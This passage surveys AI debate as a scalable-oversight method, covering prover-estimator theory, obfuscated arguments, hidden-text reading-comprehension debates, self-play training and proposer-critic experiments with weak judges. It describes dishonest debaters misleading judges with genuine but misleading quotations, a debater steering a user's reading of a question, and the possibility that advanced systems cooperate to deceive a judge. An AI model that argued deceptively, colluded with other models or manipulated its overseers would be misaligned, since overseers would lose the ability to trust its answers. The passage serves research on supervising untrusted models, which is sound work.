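| 90 of 99 studies agree | 41 | 2.2 | 4.4 points |
| 66 of 99 studies agree | 17 | 3.9 | 7.8 points |
| 55 of 99 studies agree | 6 | 9.2 | 18.3 points |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | 1 | 50 | 100 points |
| A proof with 10 steps | 1 | 10 | 20 points |
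| A proof with 50 steps | 1 | 50 | 100 points |

The stakes grow to match the sensitivity. Take a debate with one split, a limit of ρ = 4, and weights of 1/16 for the initial answer, 1/4 for the split and 1 for the judge's verdict. The claim is true, but Bob gives it 30 percent, which is 70 points too low. This saves him 0.7 × 1/16, or about 0.04. If he then gives honest probabilities for the studies, they contradict his first estimate and he loses 0.7 × 1/4, or 0.175. If he instead understates the probabilities to stay consistent, he must be off by at least 70/4, or 17.5 points, on one study. Alice picks that study, the judge confirms it, and Bob loses at least 0.175. Either way he loses more than he saved, so he would have done better to be honest from the start.

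A July 2026 revision of the original 2025 paper corrected an error in its definition of stability. It also relaxed the requirement that errors shrink from the sub-claims up to the main claim. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the first version, illustrates that requirement with Bob, who should be about 95 percent confident in the main claim if he is 90 percent confident in each sub-claim. The revised version allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows by the same factor.

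The main guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply. Suppose Alice can answer every sub-claim in her argument for all but 1 percent of questions, and the argument is stable for all but 1 percent. Then at any such equilibrium, or close enough to one, she answers more than 95 percent of questions correctly. The guarantee is an average over questions, so it can't be used to identify which answers are wrong.

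Alice's average payoff also shows whether training has worked. If she has stable arguments and uses them honestly, she can secure a known minimum. If her average stays well below it, she either often answers wrongly or lacks stable arguments, and nobody should rely on her answers. A payoff near that minimum is good evidence only if Bob is playing close to his best reply.

That condition may be hard to meet. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice's. It constructs the strategy by repeatedly checking where Alice could distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth. This requires knowing the truth, so nobody can run the procedure in practice, and training would have to find a similar strategy another way. The bound on Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a single split, and ten sub-claims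 contribute a factor of about a billion.

### Disagreement about obfuscated arguments

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but thought it should not substantially change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. In her view, the problem had always been how to tell long honest arguments from dishonest ones, because a judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The protocol does roughly this with unstable arguments, so it does not solve the examples from her 2020 work.

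This objection is largely right about proofs and other long chains of reasoning. But the protocol rewards Alice for offering better arguments. A programmer who cannot prove that every line of code is correct can supply many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one test don't undermine the case for the code. How much this helps depends on how often such evidence exists, which the theory does not settle. If Alice makes an argument stable by collecting many pieces of evidence, the protocol is safe only if those pieces are independent, and it does not check that they are. For example, fifty studies based on the same faulty dataset would look much more reassuring than they should.

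Geoffrey Irving added in the same discussion that Alice and Bob need similar knowledge. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, she may find mistakes in Bob's estimates that he could not have anticipated. For mathematical claims, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes requiring proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and using the estimator only for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

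### The October 2026 protocol

Li and colleagues designed a simpler game for the same class of stable problems. They realised that ρ equals a quantity that mathematicians already used to study how many parts of an untrusted proof someone has to check. This allows Bob to replace his probability estimates with a random inspection:

1. Alice answers the question, splits the claim into sub-claims and labels each one true or false. If her labels don't imply her answer, she loses.
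2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it exceeds an agreed limit ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more to the conclusion. Alice splits that sub-claim in the same way.
4. After an agreed number of levels *d*, the judge checks the remaining claim. Alice wins if her label is right.

If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her claim when at most 49 do, at least 17 of her 66 labels are wrong, so a random pick finds a wrong one about a quarter of the time. If the chance of picking a wrong label is at least 1/ρ at each of *d* levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/64, and 293 runs are enough to catch a liar with 99 percent probability. Checking every branch would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000, claims. Alice never loses if she is honest and has a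 suitable argument.

This is the dominant-strategy guarantee mentioned earlier. It is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, which holds only on average and requires Bob to adapt to Alice's particular way of lying. Li and colleagues therefore expect training to be more stable.

The protocol stops Alice from using an obfuscated argument at all, rather than helping Bob find the flaw in it. If she claims that RSA-2048 has no factors and splits the candidates into two ranges at each step, the sensitivity is only 2. But reaching a single candidate takes about 1,000 splits, far beyond any practical limit on *d*. Splitting the range into many more parts at each step would shorten the argument but push its sensitivity over the limit.

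Bob hardly argues in this game. He is more like an auditor who knows which records to sample, and he doesn't have to know whether any sub-claim is true. The method therefore depends heavily on the final check. Suppose the judge misjudges 5 percent of the simple claims it sees. In the example with a 1/64 chance of reaching a lie, an honest Alice would lose 5 percent of runs, while a liar might lose only 6.4 percent. Telling them apart would take many more runs, or several judges for each check. Li and colleagues' proof avoids this difficulty by assuming the final judgement is always correct.

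They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. When the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of *d* levels, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^*d* judgements, including those that Bob predicts for himself. Any protocol of this kind therefore excludes long proofs. Further progress would need some usable structure in human judgement, or a way to exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

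### A test with trained language models

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play the prover-estimator game. They used three small open models from Meta's Llama family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Both debaters began as copies of the same model and could read the passage. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

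Each training round had three debates per question. After every round, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared gap between its probability and the correct label of 0 or 1. Every fifth round, they trained the prover by reinforcement learning to increase its reward. Updating the estimator more often follows the theory, in which Bob replies to a strategy Alice has already fixed.

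Almost nothing improved. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and its Brier score fluctuated heavily, with perhaps a slight early improvement. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original model stayed nearly flat. The larger models gave similar results, with average prover rewards near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator assigned probabilities close to 50 percent to nearly everything.

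Guan and Hou say that these results do not refute the protocol. But they also call the failures structural rather than a result of scale or implementation. Their evidence doesn't support that, because the prover barely changed in training, so the results don't show where successful training would lead. The limitations they list include small models, short debates, noisy verdicts and no test with deliberately hidden flaws. They report no final-answer accuracy and no results for the two comparison methods they describe, a model that answers directly and a conventional debate.

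The experiment also departed from the protocol, in which Bob's reward is the exact opposite of Alice's and the judge sees only the last claim. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator directly on labels for the sub-claims. A team would not have those labels for questions it cannot check. Sub-claims unrelated to the main claim also break the rules, whatever the incentives, because the theory assumes that everyone can verify how the sub-claims combine.

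The results are therefore mainly evidence against this implementation. They also support a narrower criticism of the theory, that proving honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium doesn't show that ordinary training will reach that equilibrium. Guan and Hou suggest building up to the full game in stages. A team would first make sure that the judge's labels are reliable, then collect sub-claims that support their parent claims, and train the estimator on those until its probabilities are accurate. After that, it would train the two sides together and, once that training was stable, test them on arguments with hidden flaws.

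## Debates about a text that the judge cannot see

Most debate experiments between 2022 and 2024 used much simpler rules than the prover-estimator game. Two debaters had read a story that the judge had not, and each defended a different answer to a question about it. The questions again came from QuALITY, whose stories are mostly science fiction of about 5,000 words.

In one story, an alien ship is carrying a group of people through space against their will, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters who are after them. The debater defending the wrong answer quotes the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if a passenger arrives damaged, and argues that this is what bounty hunters would want. The opponent replies that the story never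 mentions bounty hunters. The quotation is genuine, but a judge who can't read the story can't directly check whether it mentions bounty hunters.

| Choice | Usual form in the hidden-text game |
|---|---|
| Form of the question | Multiple choice, cut down to two answers |
| Who picks the answers | The experimenter gives one debater the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one |
| Allowed moves | Short speeches with quotations from the story |
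| Turn order and stopping | Both sides write their opening speeches at once; the debate lasts one to three rounds, or until the judge ends it |
| The judge | A person or language model that has not read the story |
| Rewards | A debater gains when the judge favours its answer |
| Use of the outcome | A measure of judge accuracy, and in two studies a training signal |

Hiding the story from the judge, like hiding the pixels in the 2018 image game, makes the debaters experts relative to the judge. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge is little help to a human judge. The debaters' advantage is only in information, so a judge who was given the story could usually work out the answer without a debate.

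### The first trials, with one and two turns

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers as debaters. For each question, a writer defended an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended, and 50 cents for a wrong one, since wrong answers are harder to defend. The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds per question and could skim the story, so the text was not completely hidden.

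Judges saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts, or the story with both the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. On about half of the questions, where the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, accuracy was 68.0 percent with the story alone, 73.3 percent with excerpts, and 71.7 percent with excerpts and arguments. The other questions showed the same pattern. In a survey afterwards, almost a quarter of the judges said they had stopped trusting the arguments and ignored them.

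The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the misleading ones. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested this explanation by hiring new writers to rebut the existing arguments. The judges were the better half of a pool of 32. They had five minutes per judgement and again had access to the story. They were right 74.8 percent of the time with only the story and the excerpts, 72.8 percent when they also read the arguments, and 72.2 percent after reading the rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant.

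Poor writing was probably not the cause. The researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and at least 85 percent of the rebuttals clearly answered the opposing argument. But some questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers. The comparison was also demanding, because judges who saw no arguments still saw the excerpts that both sides had chosen.

### Practised debaters and a judge who asks questions

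*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) hid the story completely from the judge and let the judge take part in the debate. The 19 debaters and judges included 12 members of New York University's debate team. In each debate, the judge began by giving a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's. The judge and the two debaters then took turns until the judge ended the debate. A speech could have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine.

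As in the OpenAI trials, having the debaters write at the same time stopped either side from setting the terms of the discussion. It also kept a dishonest debater from fitting a false account around the honest one's opening. A dishonest speech often takes longer to write, and the delay can reveal who is lying, so the software showed the judge each round's speeches only when both were finished.

The judge's scoring rule heavily penalised confident mistakes, as Barnes and Christiano's rule for debaters did. If the judge ended with probability *p* on the correct answer after choosing to continue *t* times, the score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*. Ignoring the penalty for continuing, a judge who gives each answer 50 percent scores −1, one who gives the correct answer 90 percent scores −0.15, and one who gives the wrong answer 90 percent scores −3.32.

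The judge received a penalty for continuing the debate, which kept debaters from eventually quoting the whole story. For a judge who is 90 percent sure, another round is worth the penalty if it raises their confidence by about two percentage points. Debaters received the logarithm of the probability the judge gave their answer. They had no penalty for length, because a debater who expected to lose might then try to lose faster.

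Judges were right in 84 percent of the 154 debates and 74 percent of the 96 consultancies. The difference is barely statistically significant, and the mix of participants differed between the two formats because the team added consultancy partway through the project. But judges did better in debate despite seeing less of the story, on average 3.5 percent compared with 5.8 percent in consultancy. In about half of the consultancies that misled the judge, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, evidence that an opponent in a debate would have a strong incentive to supply.

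Michael and colleagues credit their better result partly to hiding the text, letting judges ask questions and not fixing the debate's length. But they changed all three at once, and changed the comparison too. No group of judges saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so the 2023 result is compatible with Parrish and colleagues' finding that the excerpts, rather than the arguments, helped judges.

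When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, with judges right 78 percent of the time in debate and 80 percent in consultancy. GPT-4 was unconvincing as an adviser when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges still reached the right answer 87 percent of the time in those cases, compared with 74 percent when it argued for the right one. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer misled judges 40 percent of the time.

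### Anthropic's trained judge

Ansh Radhakrishnan described Anthropic's version of the game in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The research agenda behind it dropped the recursive structure used in the OpenAI trials. The judge reads the whole debate, and the debaters learn for themselves what convinces the judge. If neither side makes a complete case, the debate can end undecided, which is meant to reduce the danger from obfuscated arguments.

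In earlier attempts, Anthropic's models had often failed to engage with their opponents, so the new debates had only one speech per side. Neither debater saw the other's speech, and each tried to answer the objections it expected. Software checked every quotation against the story and labelled it verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones.

The debater and the judge both started from versions of Claude 2. The debater's reward was the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, so a convincing win brought a larger reward than a narrow one. The judge learned from the correct answers to 1,586 questions. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent over 50 training steps.

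A judge that saw only the question and the two answers scored about 67 percent. Either the wording gave clues or the model remembered some of the stories. Michael and colleagues had pointed out the second risk, since the texts are freely available online. Compared with this baseline, debate added about six percentage points at the start of training and eleven at the end. The debaters also became more persuasive, but the judge was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters. The improvement came mainly from training the judge, which requires questions with known answers.

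### More persuasive debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear advantage for debate with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each speech. A copy of the model that couldn't read the story then picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Debates had three rounds of simultaneous speeches. Each debater had up to 150 words per speech and a lone adviser had up to 300, so that judges read the same amount in both settings.

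| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 21 trained judges and 47 questions. The 60 percent baseline comes from a separate set of 24 questions, because a person who has already judged a question can't answer it again without prior knowledge, so the 28-point improvement is approximate. The model judge's low score for consultancy is partly due to its gullibility. It believed the adviser about 90 percent of the time, as Julian Michael noted in a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, and a judge who always believes an adviser that is wrong half the time scores 50 percent.

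Khan and colleagues also held a tournament between 20 versions of the debaters. Versions that won more often also led the judge to the right answer more often when they debated copies of themselves, but in consultancy, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. This matters for training because a team can select for persuasiveness without knowing any correct answers. Michael and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared GPT-4 with their human debaters.

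Judges stated their confidence in each answer. Keeping only the answers with at least 75 percent confidence left 65 percent of the questions, and judges got 94 percent of those right. Pooling up to six people's judgements of the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to as high as 98 percent. Letting the judge question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. Voting helped much less in Carro and colleagues' study of unfamiliar claims, where many judges started with the same false belief.

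### Training debaters by self-play

Khan and colleagues picked the best speeches from models that did not themselves learn from the debates. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the debater itself, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. After learning from transcripts of earlier debates, it practised in two-round debates against itself:

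1. The model writes two different speeches for the same answer.
2. The debate continues separately from each speech, and at the end the judge says how confident it is in that answer.
3. Training makes the speech that led to higher confidence more likely, with a stronger push when the difference is larger.

An opening speech has two continuations, so its score is the average over both. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on people's verdicts in the earlier studies. Without this training, it sided with a lone adviser 72 percent of the time and gave poor probabilities, which would have made it a bad source of rewards.

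After self-play training, the debater beat its earlier version in 82.5 percent of their debates. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debater than with the earlier version. The judge had not learned from these debaters' speeches, and nobody had rewarded the debaters for making the judge accurate. Training advisers the same way made them more convincing but did not improve the judge's accuracy.

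Arnesen and colleagues also added two comparisons that are fairer than ordinary consultancy. Averaged over all stages of training, the results were:

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, who defends the right answer half the time | 68% |
| An adviser for each answer, read separately, with the two scores combined | 72% |
| The same two advisers, read side by side | 75% |
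| Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Debate has a nine-point advantage over ordinary consultancy, and seven of those points remain when the two sides never see each other's speeches. The other two points may not come from the sides replying to each other either, because the debaters were also trained differently from the consultants.

### Evidence or argument

Other results also suggest that exchanging arguments contributes little. One-round debates, where neither side can reply, were as useful to Arnesen and colleagues' judge as two-round debates. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker judges became much less accurate in longer debates. In another test, GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately from quotations alone than from quotations with arguments, and least accurately from arguments alone. The arguments gave the dishonest side more room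 to mislead. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81 percent said they relied mostly on the quotations.

So the gain in these experiments seems to come largely from showing the judge the relevant passages for both answers, as it did in Parrish and colleagues' first trial. Finding those passages takes some skill. In the debates that misled Khan and colleagues' human judges, the most common problem was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. But under the original theory, debate should do much more than search a long document well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* repeats an earlier warning that verified quotations and private access to the text limit how fully such experiments can test that theory.

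An opponent can still be useful without saying anything decisive. During training, Arnesen and colleagues' debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted, while the advisers quoted 70 percent fewer and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' new habits also convinced a different, untrained judge, while the advisers' worked mainly on the judge they had trained against. An unsupported claim looks worse next to a well-supported one, which may be enough to stop debaters from relying on unsupported claims.

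These debates depend on the quotation checker. If the judge couldn't tell real quotations from invented ones, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which its answer was right. Khan and colleagues' checker ignores capitalization and punctuation, then looks for an exact match in the text. It catches invented quotations but not real ones taken out of context, and it can't confirm that something is absent from the text. It doesn't catch the invented bounty hunters, because the debater who made them up quotes the story accurately. Only the opponent can object, and the judge has to infer from the lack of a better quotation that none exists. Many real questions have no trusted text to check against. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates in physics could rely on experimental data instead, but some of what a strong model has learned may have no source it can cite.

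### What assigned sides cost

Assigning sides guarantees that someone defends the truth and that an uninformed judge has a baseline accuracy of 50 percent. It also forces one debater to argue for something false, and models trained to be honest tend to do this badly. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had the wrong answer. These concessions make debate look better than it is. If the dishonest debater always gives up, the judge is right 100 percent of the time without learning how to handle a capable liar.

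This was one reason for using long stories, which usually contain something that can support a wrong answer. On factual and mathematical questions, Khan and colleagues could not stop the concessions by rewording the instructions. They also warn against telling only the dishonest debater to deceive, because this makes concessions more likely and because in real use nobody would know which debater should get those instructions.

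Michael and colleagues compare assigning each debater a side to a trial in which each lawyer fights for a client. Such trials are usually criticized because the better lawyer wins, but running the same model on both sides largely removes that problem. The alternative is a neutral magistrate who gathers the evidence, but an AI system could do that job only if people already knew how to make it seek the truth. The comparison with a trial also assumes that the debaters oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which reused the QuALITY game to study how judges cope with stronger debaters, notes that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

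Fabien Roger argued in *Open consultancy* (2024) that an untrusted AI system can safely choose its own answer if its training rewards it for giving the most convincing answer and justification it can. Such a system will usually choose the true answer if the truth is usually easier to make convincing. Experiments that assign sides can't show whether this happens.

### Choosing between two supplied answers

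Even a perfect judge of these debates can only pick one of two answers that someone else wrote. The experimenters built each pair around an answer they knew to be right, and Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every careful reader had agreed. A user with a new question would not have such a pair, or any guarantee that one of the answers was right. If both answers are wrong, the judge will still pick one. In his talk, Michael said that how such a choice could push a model in the right direction was "a little bit underexplored".

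The answer key also changes what the judge is deciding. Michael and colleagues told their judges to find the answer the question's author had marked as correct, so when a question was ambiguous, the debaters argued about what its author probably meant. A real user's question has no answer key, and its meaning depends on why the user is asking, which the debaters might have to find out before committing to an answer. Michael and colleagues point out that this creates a new opportunity for manipulation, since a debater could talk the user into a version of the question that leads to the answer the debater favors.

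Michael also distinguished between a supervisor who judges more accurately and a model that answers more truthfully. All of these studies measured the supervisor's accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues' training made the debater better at defending whichever answer it received, but nobody tested whether it also became better at choosing an answer.

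## Debates in which the judge sees all the evidence

In the hidden-text game, the judge lacks only information. In a harder case, the judge can read everything the debaters can and still cannot tell whether an answer is right. The debaters can then help only by pointing to a part of the problem small enough for the judge to work out.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared debates in which the judge sees all the evidence with debates in which it doesn't. They took 128 two-answer questions from each of nine sources. For three sources, the debaters had read an article that the judge couldn't see. For the other six, which covered subjects including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge saw everything. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model and three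 weaker ones.

With assigned sides, debate beat consultancy on every type of question. Its results were weaker when compared with a judge who saw all the evidence and answered alone. Debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better without it. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect the results are partly due to training, which gives models far more practice at answering questions than at judging arguments.

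### Letting one debater choose its answer

Kenton and colleagues also wanted to know whether a weak judge would reward a strong model's own mistakes. They compared open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it believes, with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would give if asked directly and its opponent defends the other. They reused the existing debates for this, noting which debater had happened to receive the model's preferred answer. That answer was correct for 88 percent of the questions with a hidden article, 84 percent of the other text questions and 71 percent of those with images.

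In open consultancy, judges believed the adviser about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they caught many more wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more right ones. Overall accuracy did not improve, because right answers were much more common. Suppose the adviser is right on 84 of 100 questions, and a judge who hears only the adviser accepts 90 percent of its answers, whether right or wrong. The judge then gives about 77 correct verdicts. If adding an opponent makes the judge accept only 80 percent of the right answers but reject 60 percent of the wrong ones, the judge still gives about 77 correct verdicts but accepts about 6 wrong answers instead of 14.

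A team that uses verdicts as rewards might prefer the debate for that reason, since rewarding a mistake trains the model to repeat it. But the opponent has to attack the model's answer even when it is correct, as it usually was here. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose their answers freely, even if they picked the same one.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues gave the opponent part of that freedom in their proposer-critic debates. The critic may agree with the proposer's solution or dispute it. It gives its reasons but doesn't write a rival solution.

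The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A program can check both kinds of solution, so the experimenters knew which verdicts were right. They used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same family. On their own, the debaters solved 61 to 74 percent of the problems and the judges 13 to 65 percent.

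Plain accuracy is a poor measure here. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who approves everything is 70 percent accurate without checking anything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the labels "correct" and "incorrect". The score for each label is twice the number of solutions that rightly received it, divided by the sum of the number that received it and the number that should have received it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

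The judge who approves everything scores 140/170, or 82, for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", for an average of 41. Another judge approves 50 of the 70 right solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones. This judge is also 70 percent accurate, but scores 100/130, or 77, for "correct" and 40/70, or 57, for "incorrect", for an average of 67.

In June 2026, the team added three mathematics comparisons to its post about the experiments, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The scores for all eight comparisons are below. Qwen is Alibaba's family of open models, and gpt-oss is OpenAI's. The numbers in the model names are sizes in billions of parameters.

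| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Proposer defends solution | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
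| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In the original five comparisons, debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. For the larger Qwen pair, simpler judge instructions improved the judge's results in consultancy and reduced debate's lead from 14 points to 7.3. On the programming problems, debate still did better when the judge was given a second independent consultant to match the extra computation used in debate.

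For those three pairs, debate also did at least 15 points better than showing the judge the solution alone. The mathematics results are weaker. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points, but the judge did just as well with only the solution. Letting the proposer defend itself in consultancy made the judge approve more wrong answers, and debate only avoided that harm. With the smallest judge, a full debate did five points worse than no debate.

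Debate helped mostly by leading judges to reject more wrong solutions. For the three successful pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often in debate than in consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often in both. Rebuttals added almost nothing, since the judges of these pairs gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time when they saw only the critic's opening. These results don't show whether rebuttals are useful during training.

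Julian Michael, who had worked on the earlier hidden-text experiments, questioned the use of macro-F1 in a comment on the post. Even random verdicts can score higher if they are split more evenly between the two labels, and a lone adviser tends to push a judge towards approval. Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on programming. Random verdicts with the same approval rates would score 49.8 in debate and 48.7 in consultancy, a gap of about one point, compared with the actual gap of 14. Accuracy was also higher in debate, by 7.6 points for that pair and by about 11 for both pairs on the grid puzzles. The gain is therefore real, though smaller when measured by accuracy.

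### What the critic has to be good at

Debate helped some pairs and not others, and the difference can't be explained by checking a solution being easier than finding one, which is why people often expect critics to help. Checking was easier for every debater in the original five comparisons. The models solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems themselves but could tell right solutions from wrong ones 76 to 91 percent of the time. Checking was equally the easier task for the two pairs for which debate did nothing.

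Elasky and colleagues found that the gap between the critic's score and the judge's was a better predictor of whether debate helps. They scored the critic's statements that it agreed or disagreed in the same way as verdicts, and compared them with the verdicts of a judge who saw only the solution. Where debate helped, the critic scored clearly higher. For the smaller Qwen pair on programming, the critic led by just 0.7 points, and for gpt-oss it was slightly behind, so the judge had no better opinion to learn from.

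*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* selected a debater that ranked higher on public leaderboards, but a higher rank does not guarantee this advantage on a particular set of questions. The larger AI judges in that study had little to learn from the debates.

The judge also has to check what the critic says, as in a successful case from the first version of the post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal). The task was to build a tree (a branching diagram with one root) from *n* points. The sizes of all the subtrees, each made up of a point and everything below it, had to add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program reported that the task was impossible only if *s* was less than *n*. On its own, the judge tried the sample inputs and an easy special case, then approved the program.

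The critic pointed out that the true minimum for the sum of the subtree sizes is 2*n* − 1, because the root's subtree contains all *n* points and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains at least one. With three points, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, yet the program would accept a request for 3. The judge worked through this example, confirmed it and changed its verdict. Checking the claim took only a few steps and no expertise in competitive programming.

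In a gpt-oss example, the critic was just as helpful, but the judge still failed. The critic correctly pointed out that the program gave the wrong output when its input was 0. The judge made a table of checks, but the row for 0 described a special case that the program did not contain, and the judge then confidently dismissed the objection.

A review of the judges' written verdicts suggests that this was typical. Judges in the three successful pairs had done some checking of their own in 91 to 100 percent of their correct verdicts in full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 percent of cases in consultancy but only 31 percent in debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67 to 53 percent. After a critic had spoken, these two judges mostly summarised the two sides.

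Written checks don't prove that a judge is thinking independently. In their June update, Elasky and colleagues reported that the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the problems that mislead a critic are harder. But the team now thinks the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, even though it was told to solve the problem itself. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score was also within three points of the critic's, so a team could have got nearly the same labels by asking the critic alone.

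The condition is best treated as a hypothesis, because it rests on five pairs, and the three for which debate worked were also the most capable. In the two failures, the critic had no advantage and the judge did little checking, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either problem alone would have made debate fail. The mathematics results fit the condition only partly, since debate with gpt-oss beat consultancy but didn't beat the judge who saw only the solution.

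Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone uses debate to label new kinds of work. The team would take a small set of examples with known labels, measure whether the critic beats the judge, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims. This is sensible for code but much harder for a research proposal, because the team lacks reliable labels.

The wording of the judge's question matters too. In early trials with mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, even on problems published too recently for them to have memorised. A critic could point out a real mistake in the reasoning and still mislead the judge, who had to rule only on the final answer. They suggest marking each step against a rubric, so that the critic's objections and the judge's verdict concern the same thing.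 They also abandoned a version with two proposers, because neither debater has any reason to respond to the other if its reward depends only on whether its own answer is right.

### Is a critic that may agree still an opponent?

Michael's more basic objection was that a model that inspects an answer and reports honestly on it is not an adversary. The design sounded to him like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help. He thought scalable oversight research should test the adversarial game, because the aim is to supervise models that may not be honest.

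Elasky and colleagues agreed that their game was not adversarial. They had wanted a fair comparison with open consultancy, and Kenton had suggested leaving the critic free to choose. They also described rewards that might make the game work in training. If the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both lose when they are wrong and receive nothing when they are right. They plan to train models with these rewards and with the usual zero-sum ones.

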